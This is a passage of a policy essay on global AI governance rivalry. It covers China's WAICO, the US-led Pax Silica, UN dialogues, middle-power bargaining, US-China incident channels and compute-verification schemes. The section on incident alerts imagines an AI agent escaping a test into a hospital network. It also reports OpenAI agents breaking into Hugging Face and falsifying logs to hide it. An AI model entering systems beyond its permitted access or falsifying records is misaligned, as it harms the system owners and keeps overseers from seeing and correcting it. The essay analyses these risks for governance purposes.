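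WAICO could still influence national rules. The Business Times argues that WAICO does not need formal authority to shape how the world uses AI. SESEC notes that most of its members have limited technical capacity, and a country without its own experts may adopt whatever practices come with the help it receives. For example, officials might attend a course in Shanghai and buy a Chinese system through WAICO. If they have no safety checklist of their own, they might use the supplier's, and a Chinese standard could become the local one without a vote.

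So far, this influence is more a possibility than an established fact. China plans about 5,000 training places through centres linked to the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and other groups. Even if all the places went to Africans, each African Union member would get only about 90. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards.

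WAICO's members also have their own aims. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, warned against "unilateral coercive measures" and called for action against the military use of AI, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran is under heavy American sanctions, so it has its own reason to want an organisation that opposes restrictions on technology.

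### The American club

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths among friendly countries. Its declaration is non-binding. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting AI policies that favour growth, according to Tanner and colleagues.

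Pax Silica may influence trade more through a planned tracking platform than through its declarations. The State Department plans to fund the platform, which would record where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and help trusted shipments pass through customs faster. The first trial will take place in Panama. If other countries adopted the platform, exporters everywhere would have a reason to collect the information it required, even if their governments had not signed any of the declarations.

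Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, the American group. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at WAICO's launch, three weeks after his country joined Pax Silica. The EU has joined only Pax Silica. Neither group seems to require its members to stay out of the other, so membership is a poor guide to whose rules a country will adopt.

### The summits and the UN

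Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause serious harm and promised to cooperate. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. One of them was the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

The powers disagreed openly by the Paris summit of February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. USIP, a research institute funded by the US Congress, described a split between a cautious European approach and a race for supremacy, with India arguing for a middle course. The summits' names also changed, from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in 2026. According to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global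 AI partnership*, Saudi Arabia announced in New Delhi that it was the first Arab country to join the Global Partnership on AI, a group linked to the OECD.

None of the summit statements is legally binding. Their most useful effect has probably been to get companies to publish safety plans, which outsiders can check.

In July 2026, all 193 UN member states could join companies, researchers and campaigners at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Participants can discuss rules but not make them. The UN General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

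The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. China has promoted capacity-building for years. It sponsored a UN resolution on the subject in 2024, and its spokesman said at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* that every country has a right to the basic capabilities for developing AI independently. Many governments would want to build AI capacity even if China didn't promote it, but they have reason to welcome a great power that agrees with them.

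The American position is less attractive to them. A White House adviser spoke in Geneva about adoption and economic growth, and in September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In Geneva, the EU asked for credible, independent science and warned against a race to the bottom.

A UN scientific panel of 40 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published its first report before the dialogue. It found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. The panel made no policy recommendations because its chairs feared that doing so would politicise the evidence. Leaving them out may help governments that disagree about policy to accept the same facts, but it also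 makes the report easy to ignore.

Safety measures can conflict with countries' access to AI. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". This objection applies to American chip controls, and it would also apply to an international agreement that restricted dangerous open-weight models. Negotiators who wanted such an agreement might have to offer poorer countries access to safer models in return.

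### Who writes the tests?

Technical standards are usually voluntary, but they gain force when a law refers to them or a large buyer requires them. The EU's rules for high-risk AI depend on them, so the experts who write the standards will decide much of what those rules mean in practice.

International bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also work on AI standards. At its summit in July 2026, the ITU held a workshop on AI testing that built on the work of one of its study groups. At the same summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative for evaluating AI models and invited organisations around the world to pool their tests and expertise.

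Shared tests would help countries that cannot afford to develop their own, but they would also spread the idea of safety built into them. One test might measure whether a model helps users build a biological weapon, while another might also check whether it criticises a government. If a hospital or ministry abroad bought only models that passed the second test, it would favour developers who restrict political speech, perhaps unintentionally. There is little public evidence yet that either power has gained such influence through AI standards, and the Chinese initiative is too new to judge.

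### Is AI research splitting in two?

Countries that do research together may find it easier to agree on rules, because their experts know one another and use the same methods. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examines whether the world's AI researchers are dividing into an American and a Chinese camp. It covers nearly two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021 and 1.2 million other papers that cited them, collected from OpenAlex, a public database of scientific work.

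Counting joint papers would be misleading, because large countries write more of them with every partner. In 2021, Italian researchers wrote 198 AI papers with French colleagues, and Tunisian researchers wrote 52. Those papers made up about 5% of Italy's international collaborations and about 15% of Tunisia's.

Gallo and colleagues therefore compared each pair of countries' joint papers with the number expected by chance. In their statistical model, every country kept, on average, its total number of joint papers and its number of partner countries, but the partners were otherwise random. They then calculated a z-score, which is the real number of joint papers minus the expected number, divided by the typical random variation. If the model predicted 100 joint papers with a typical variation of 10, a real total of 130 would give a z-score of 3. They called a tie significant if its score averaged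 more than 2 from 2017 to 2021. They measured citations between countries in a similar way.

The United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with only 17, mostly neighbours or long-standing partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The two powers had no significant tie with each other. American and Chinese researchers wrote more papers together over the years, but fewer than expected from their total output, and the shortfall widened from 2000 to 2021.

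Other countries moved in different directions:

| Direction of research ties | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | Britain, Germany |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

Australia and Spain are harder to classify because one analysis in the paper shows them moving closer to both the United States and China, while another groups them with countries moving closer only to China. These trends also don't show how close a country currently is to either power. India, for example, moved away from the United States but still had a significant tie with it.

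The collaboration data end in 2021, before the American chip controls, ChatGPT and WAICO. The split therefore began well before the current policies, and the study cannot show whether those policies have made it worse.

Gallo and colleagues reasonably warn that polarised research could threaten global regulation, but research ties have not predicted political choices well so far. Researchers in both Taiwan and South Korea moved towards China, yet Taiwan endorsed the principles of Pax Silica and South Korea's parliament passed an AI law that resembles the EU's. Shared research may help experts understand one another, but governments also have to consider security and trade.

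### Can third countries play the powers against each other?

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that some middle powers do more than receive rules. It calls them "technological swing states", countries with real technical ability and no exclusive loyalty to Washington or Beijing.

Tran argues that even developers cannot fully explain why a large AI model gives a particular answer, so regulators rely on audits, certificates and documented procedures instead. The United States and China cannot easily verify each other's claims about AI, so a technically capable country that both trust could gain influence by certifying systems or translating between the two sets of rules. Tran studies three countries, each with its own strategy.

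#### South Korea: delay

South Korea makes more than 60% of the world's memory chips. In 2024, over half of its chip exports went to China, while it relied on the United States for defence. Tran argues that South Korea gains by putting off a choice between the two countries. After Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2022, Seoul won exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their factories in China.

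The exemptions are the paper's best evidence that a third country can bargain with a great power, because South Korea obtained something valuable that Washington would otherwise have refused. But they depended on American goodwill, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. Tran also counts South Korea's place among the most trusted countries in the AI Diffusion Rule as a gain, but Washington soon abandoned the rule.

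#### Singapore: choosing piece by piece

Singapore cooperates with different powers on different subjects. It published a voluntary framework for AI governance in 2019 and has since updated it, drawing on international practice. Industry groups have used the framework as a template. Undersea cables and large data centres make Singapore important to the region's internet traffic, so its procedures can affect companies in neighbouring countries.

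Tran shows that Singapore influences how others write rules. Its governance framework is respected, but the American chip rules of November 2026 still treat the country as a smuggling risk.

#### India: changing the subject

India tries to influence what the discussion is about. Tran says that India, as host of the G20 summit in 2023, moved attention from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and that negotiators later adopted some of this language. The governments that ranked capacity-building first at the UN in 2026 had similar priorities. However, China was promoting the same theme and many poorer countries already held that view, so it is hard to say how much of the change India caused.

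India's refusal to join WAICO fits the idea of a swing state better. India can speak for poorer countries without accepting China as their leader, and it still attended the G7 summit in France as a partner in June.

#### How much bargaining power do they have?

Tran acknowledges that three cases are only a start, does not claim that the countries planned these strategies, and does not offer a full theory of cause and effect. No middle power in the three cases certifies an AI system to the satisfaction of both Washington and Beijing, so the boldest part of the argument also lacks an example.

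The cases better support the narrower claim that some countries can win exceptions and choose which foreign ideas to adopt. Their success depends on what they have to offer. South Korea has memory chips, and India has a huge population and influence among developing countries. Togo and Dominica, both WAICO members, have much less to bargain with, although Beijing values their support because it makes the organisation look global.

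Countries also want different things from the great powers. A typology from Fudan University, in Shanghai, describes most African Union members as putting development first and ASEAN as balancing between sets of rules. It places India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that want to shape their own rules. A government that mainly wants affordable AI may willingly accept a supplier's standards, so adopting foreign rules is not always a sign of weakness.

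Third countries have the most freedom where the powers compete for their support, as with votes, memberships and sales of AI models, and much less where one power controls something they cannot replace. Malaysia and Indonesia could join WAICO without US permission, but they need it to import many advanced American chips.

Kazakhstan can belong to both the American and Chinese groups because neither power has made it choose. If the United States offered easier chip licences only to countries outside WAICO, or if China reserved its best models for members, staying in both would become harder. Each power has a reason to hesitate, because a country forced to choose might choose the other side.

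## Can rivals agree on limits while they compete?

Third countries can bargain over whose rules they adopt, but any effective limit on the most capable AI models requires both the American and Chinese governments to take part, because companies in their two countries build nearly all of those models. The two governments have discussed AI since 2023. They have agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and they plan to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they have not agreed to limit what their companies build.

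### Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, and authorised further talks. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva the following May. Four attendees interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) recalled that the Americans wanted to discuss AI escaping human control, while the Chinese dismissed that danger as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. The two governments' statements afterwards showed the same split, with Washington raising China's misuse of AI and Beijing objecting to American restrictions.

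Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thinks they found talk of extreme risks abstract because China was less focused on building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was ever that uninterested in AGI or that unaware of its risks. He points out that Chinese researchers follow American work closely and complain openly about their shortage of chips.

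In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's statement was narrower than a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how people often describe it. A country could use AI to detect incoming missiles and still honor the statement, as long as a person decided whether to fire back. If the AI reported an attack that was not happening, that person would still control the decision but would be making it based on false information.

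The pledge included no inspections. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but says the team showed little interest until Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. The commitments in their governments' published texts are much thinner than some of the statements officials made to reporters:

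| Summit | In official texts | In officials' remarks | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No mention of AI in the American fact sheet | American interest in an emergency channel | Whether there would be a channel at all |
| Washington, September | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | American plans to discuss testing models before release | Definitions, staff, alert threshold and response |
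| Shenzhen, November | In the Chinese account, Xi's call for human control of AI | Human involvement in major military operations; "joint guardrails" | The meaning of both promises, and any way to check them |

#### Beijing

Just before the May summit, a senior American official told reporters that the two countries should set up a channel to communicate about AI. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, beef and rare earths among the results and does not mention AI.

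The Chinese and U.S. leaders agreed to seek a relationship of "strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase. Washington mainly wanted to keep trade disputes manageable. Beijing also wanted limits on competition and respect for its "core interests", including Taiwan. An agreement on AI could fail in the same way if the two sides signed the same words but expected different conduct.

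Beijing had its own reason to want a safety agreement. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explained in DigiChina that Chinese officials feared American companies would build powerful hacking tools and deny China access to them, leaving its telecoms networks and logistics exposed. She thinks this gives China an incentive to support shared practices on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

#### Washington

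Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on September 20. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way to share information about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026), from the Hungarian site Infostart. Roytburg reported that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, although the Geneva talks had taken place two years earlier.

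On the morning of September 24, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

The published results were more cooperative than Trump's post. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains nearly the same commitments. The Chinese text adds that the two countries' armed forces will sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

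The American and Chinese texts differ on what the dialogue is about. According to the White House, the leaders agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Bessent seems to use the new term for AI in general, but researchers usually use it to mean AI far beyond human ability. A channel for incidents involving that kind of AI would not cover any system that exists today.

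Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That goal is not among the eight results that China published.

#### Shenzhen

The third summit took place on November 19. The next day, Bessent made the most specific claim of the year, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), but the announcement was a large change from his position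 in September.

China's official account supports these claims only in part. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi's view that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It did not present this as a joint promise or mention military AI, guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel. Xi may have agreed to more in private, but until Beijing confirms it, the military understanding rests on an American official's interview.

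### Did the November talks happen?

By early December, there was no public record that a separate meeting on the incident channel had taken place in November. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The leaders' own conversation may have been the promised exchange, which is how The Korea Times had read the September fact sheet. Officials may also have met without announcing it. In either case, it would still be unclear how the channel is supposed to work.

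### How would an incident alert work?

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and enters a Shanghai hospital's network. The company first has to notice the escape and tell the US government. An American official then has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report and, if it is, contact someone in Beijing who can judge what the warning means. Each of these steps needs rules or people that neither government has publicly described.

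In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal requirement, though the proposed FRONTIER Act would create one. Triolo also expects the channel to need technical staff, perhaps at the countries' existing AI safety institutions.

The experts in VOA's article suggest different thresholds for an alert. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the agent in Shanghai only copied a few files, it would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

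A low threshold for reporting incidents would give both governments' staff practice before a real emergency, whereas under a high threshold the first message might arrive during one. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide it, and another OpenAI model has entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. But governments will be reluctant to tell a rival about every failure at their leading companies.

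Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and cited by EconoTimes, warned that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A warning from the government whose AI escaped would help, even though the recipient couldn't fully trust it, since a government that had deliberately attacked a hospital could also claim that its AI had escaped. But if the warning included the times of the break-in and the addresses of the computers involved, the hospital could check them against its own records.

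Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should quickly hear about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, but an alert about a minor break-in could stay with technical staff.

### Which limits are easiest to agree on?

Two rivals are more likely to accept a limit if both would suffer from the harm it prevents, if each could see the other breaking it, and if neither would lose much by complying. The proposals discussed in 2026 differ a good deal on these points:

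| Limit | Would both suffer without it? | Could each see a breach? | What would compliance cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous models from terrorists | Yes | Often, for published models | Little for screening, more for limits on open models |
| Incident alerts | Yes, if an accident looks like an attack | Sometimes, after the event | Embarrassment and some secrets |
| Human control of nuclear use | Yes | Hardly at all | Very little |
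| Human control of other military action | Yes, if fighting escalates by mistake | Hardly at all | Speed in combat |
| Slower frontier training | They disagree about the danger | Only with intrusive checks | The American lead, or China's chance to catch up |

#### Terrorists and criminals

Neither government gains if a terrorist uses AI to make a virus. Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that countries should start with agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. According to Roytburg, he wanted governments to then develop ways to verify one another's promises, and after that a global alert system.

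Some measures would require little sacrifice. Both countries could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and neither would fall behind in AI by doing so. A limit on open-weight models would be harder for China to accept because these models are its most successful AI export. Compliance would be easy to check, however, since anyone can download a published model and test it.

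Limits on AI are harder to agree on for hacking than for biology. The two governments may both want to keep powerful hacking models away from criminals, but their intelligence services want to use such models themselves. An agreement could limit who gets access without limiting what the models can do. Triolo suggested in DigiChina that Washington at least consider letting China use American frontier models for cyber defence. That would protect Chinese hospitals and power grids, but it would also help China repair systems that American intelligence services may want to enter.

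#### Military decisions

The 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons was easy to make because neither country wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Bessent's understanding would cover many more situations. In the interview, he described it first as human involvement in "any" military decision made by AI and then as a ban on autonomous AI in "major" military actions.

Those are quite different promises. Some ship-defence guns can already fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. The first version might prohibit that, while the second probably would not. The second would also allow a general to order an attack by thousands of drones that choose their own targets, since a human started the operation.

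Foreign observers would struggle to tell whether either country was complying. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer examined a computer's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. Such an understanding might still influence how armed forces train and what they buy. It would be weakest in a war between the two countries, when each would have the most to gain from faster decisions.

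#### Slower training

A slowdown would probably be the hardest of these limits to agree on. The two governments do not clearly agree on how serious the danger of losing control of AI is. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on AI governance because they saw a winner-take-all race.

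Limits that applied to both countries would also affect them differently. American companies would reach a cap on model size first, and Chinese companies could then catch up, whereas a freeze at each country's current level would preserve the American lead. Each government could therefore describe the version it disliked as a victory for the other. The kind of pacing Amodei proposes avoids part of this problem, because the United States could slow down alone while its lead lasted.

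Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which shows that a company can sometimes slow down without waiting for a rival. A national government would find a long slowdown harder to justify if it could not tell whether its rival had slowed down too.

### What would it take to verify a computing limit?

A limit on computing power is one of the more promising kinds to verify, because training a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips, and chips are easier to count than algorithms. Suppose both countries agreed that no company would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. They would also have to agree on how to count those operations, including those in later rounds of training. Otherwise a company could divide one large run into several smaller ones.

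Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a system that could check such a limit. It would work in three stages:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can secretly collect a large number.
2. Software built into the chips occasionally saves a copy of the model's weights during training.
3. The developer keeps records of the training run. Inspectors use them to confirm that the run produced those weights and stayed within the limit.

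The design tries to let inspectors do this without giving away the developer's data and methods.

Tracking would have to begin with existing chips, and nobody knows exactly how many China has. ChinaTalk's estimate includes about 450,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. One percent of those, or about 4,500, could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over four months at full speed. Real training is less efficient, so it might take most of a year. A data centre housing them would need only about six megawatts of electricity and could be hard to distinguish from an ordinary factory.

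A higher limit would be easier to check. Performing 10²⁸ operations in the same time would take about 450,000 H100s, more than five times the computing power of Huawei's data centre in Horinger. A site of that size would be very hard to hide. But a higher limit would also allow more dangerous models, and developers keep learning to do more with the same computing power. The two governments would therefore have to lower the limit over time, which would make it harder to check.

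China told its companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, citing security risks, so it is unlikely to welcome American chips designed to record what Chinese companies are training. American officials would have similar doubts about records from Huawei's chips. Both sides would need to inspect the chips' designs and software, and their companies would fear losing trade secrets.

Even a perfect count of training operations would miss some of the AI development people want to slow down, because a company could use its chips to run thousands of automated AI researchers instead of training one enormous model. To enforce limits on automated research, inspectors would need to know how a company used its chips every day, which is far more intrusive than checking the size of a finished model.

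No such system operates between the United States and China, and building one could take years. Smaller steps might help in the meantime. Chan suggested in EconoTimes that the countries begin by exchanging nonsensitive technical information. They could, for example, both test the same open-weight model and compare results. This would show whether their experts can agree on what counts as dangerous, though it would not verify any limit.

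### Containment and cheating

Chinese officials fear that a safety agreement would hold China back permanently. Xi said in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Beijing has evidence for this fear. The Commerce Department announced its restrictions on rented chips on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent also said American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

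Chinese commentators linked the two subjects. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, said in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the United States needed to address the friction caused by its new chip rule. China has a commercial interest in this argument, since weaker controls would help its companies catch up, but the argument may still be sincere. A country with less computing power that has to accept a ceiling on training might reasonably ask whether the stronger country would ever let it grow.

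Americans worry that China would cheat on an agreement and that its terms would be bad for the United States. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind, wins concessions as a result and then benefits more than Washington expected. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the talks on cybersecurity under President Obama. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the newspaper that some people in the United States wonder whether China's focus on practical uses of AI conceals an AGI programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

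Most insiders doubt that such a programme exists, according to the newspaper, but the suspicion that it does is hard to disprove. Chinese suspicions of the United States would also be hard to disprove, because American companies often keep their best models in-house and public releases would not show whether development had slowed. Verification would help with both fears about cheating but not with the fear of containment, because China could confirm that the United States was obeying every rule and still think the rules were unfair.

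A serious offer from Washington would have to limit the United States as well. If it proposed safety tests that applied equally to Anthropic and DeepSeek, Beijing would find it harder to dismiss them as containment. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for now is to discuss the risks and what each country can do about them within its own system. That requires much less trust, because each country can keep its own safety rules even if the other abandons its own.

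Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may already be close to the limit of what the relationship can support, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could help the two governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

### Should safety talks be separate from trade?

The two governments could protect safety talks by keeping them separate from bargaining over tariffs, minerals and chips. Neither should be able to suspend warnings to get cheaper rare earths. If the current trade truce collapses, the governments will probably be angrier with each other and more likely to misread an AI accident, so they will need the incident channel more.

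The subjects are already partly separate. The new Board of Trade covers "non-sensitive goods", which Liu thinks excludes AI and advanced chips. The two sides did not discuss American chip controls at the New York talks, according to a Reuters report cited by Infostart. But Bessent and He Lifeng led both the trade and the AI discussions, and Roytburg reported that weaker chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week.

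Separating safety completely from chip policy could remove China's main reason to accept burdensome limits. It could also let Washington tighten chip controls while asking Beijing to treat safety as a different matter, which is roughly what happened in November. The case for separation is strongest for incident alerts, since they demand little of either side and both need them in a crisis. A limit on computing power could not be separated from chip policy, because inspectors would have to count the chips and China would want to know how many it could buy.

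### Market access for certified countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager and colleagues (2023) propose using trade to enforce safety. An international organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them, instead of inspecting every company itself.

Countries in the scheme would refuse to import goods if any part of their supply chain used AI from an uncertified place. They could also stop selling those places the chips and other inputs that AI companies need. If Brazil joined and a neighbouring country did not, a factory there that relied on locally developed AI could lose customers in Brazil. The factory would then have a reason to ask its government to adopt the standards.

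Similar systems exist in other fields. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments apply them. American aviation officials can restrict airlines from countries with inadequate oversight. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then become more cautious about doing business there.

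Certification could reduce the incentive to weaken safety rules, because a country that weakened them would lose customers. It also partly addresses China's fear of containment because, unlike American export controls, it would reward safety. China as a whole could qualify by enforcing the same standards as other countries, and the United States would lose its certificate if it failed to enforce them.

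The scheme would depend heavily on who wrote the standards. China might want them to include content controls, the EU might want protections for fundamental rights, and the United States might reject the organisation, since Trump has told the UN that he opposes global control of AI. A standard limited to catastrophic risks would have the best chance of agreement, because those harms cross borders and countries do not need to share political values to fear them.

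Enforcement would also be hard. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of toys, but they cannot easily tell which AI model helped design them. People can also download an open-weight model from an uncertified country without anything passing through customs. Few countries could afford to stop trading with the United States or China if either failed its audit. The scheme would pressure smaller countries, but it would work on the two great powers only if both had already decided to join.

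It also leaves out military AI, so it could not enforce the understanding Bessent described. Governments would have to distinguish civilian from military systems even though the same frontier model can serve both. If a company trained a model for its armed forces and later sold a version to the public, inspectors would need to know whether the original training had met the civilian standard.
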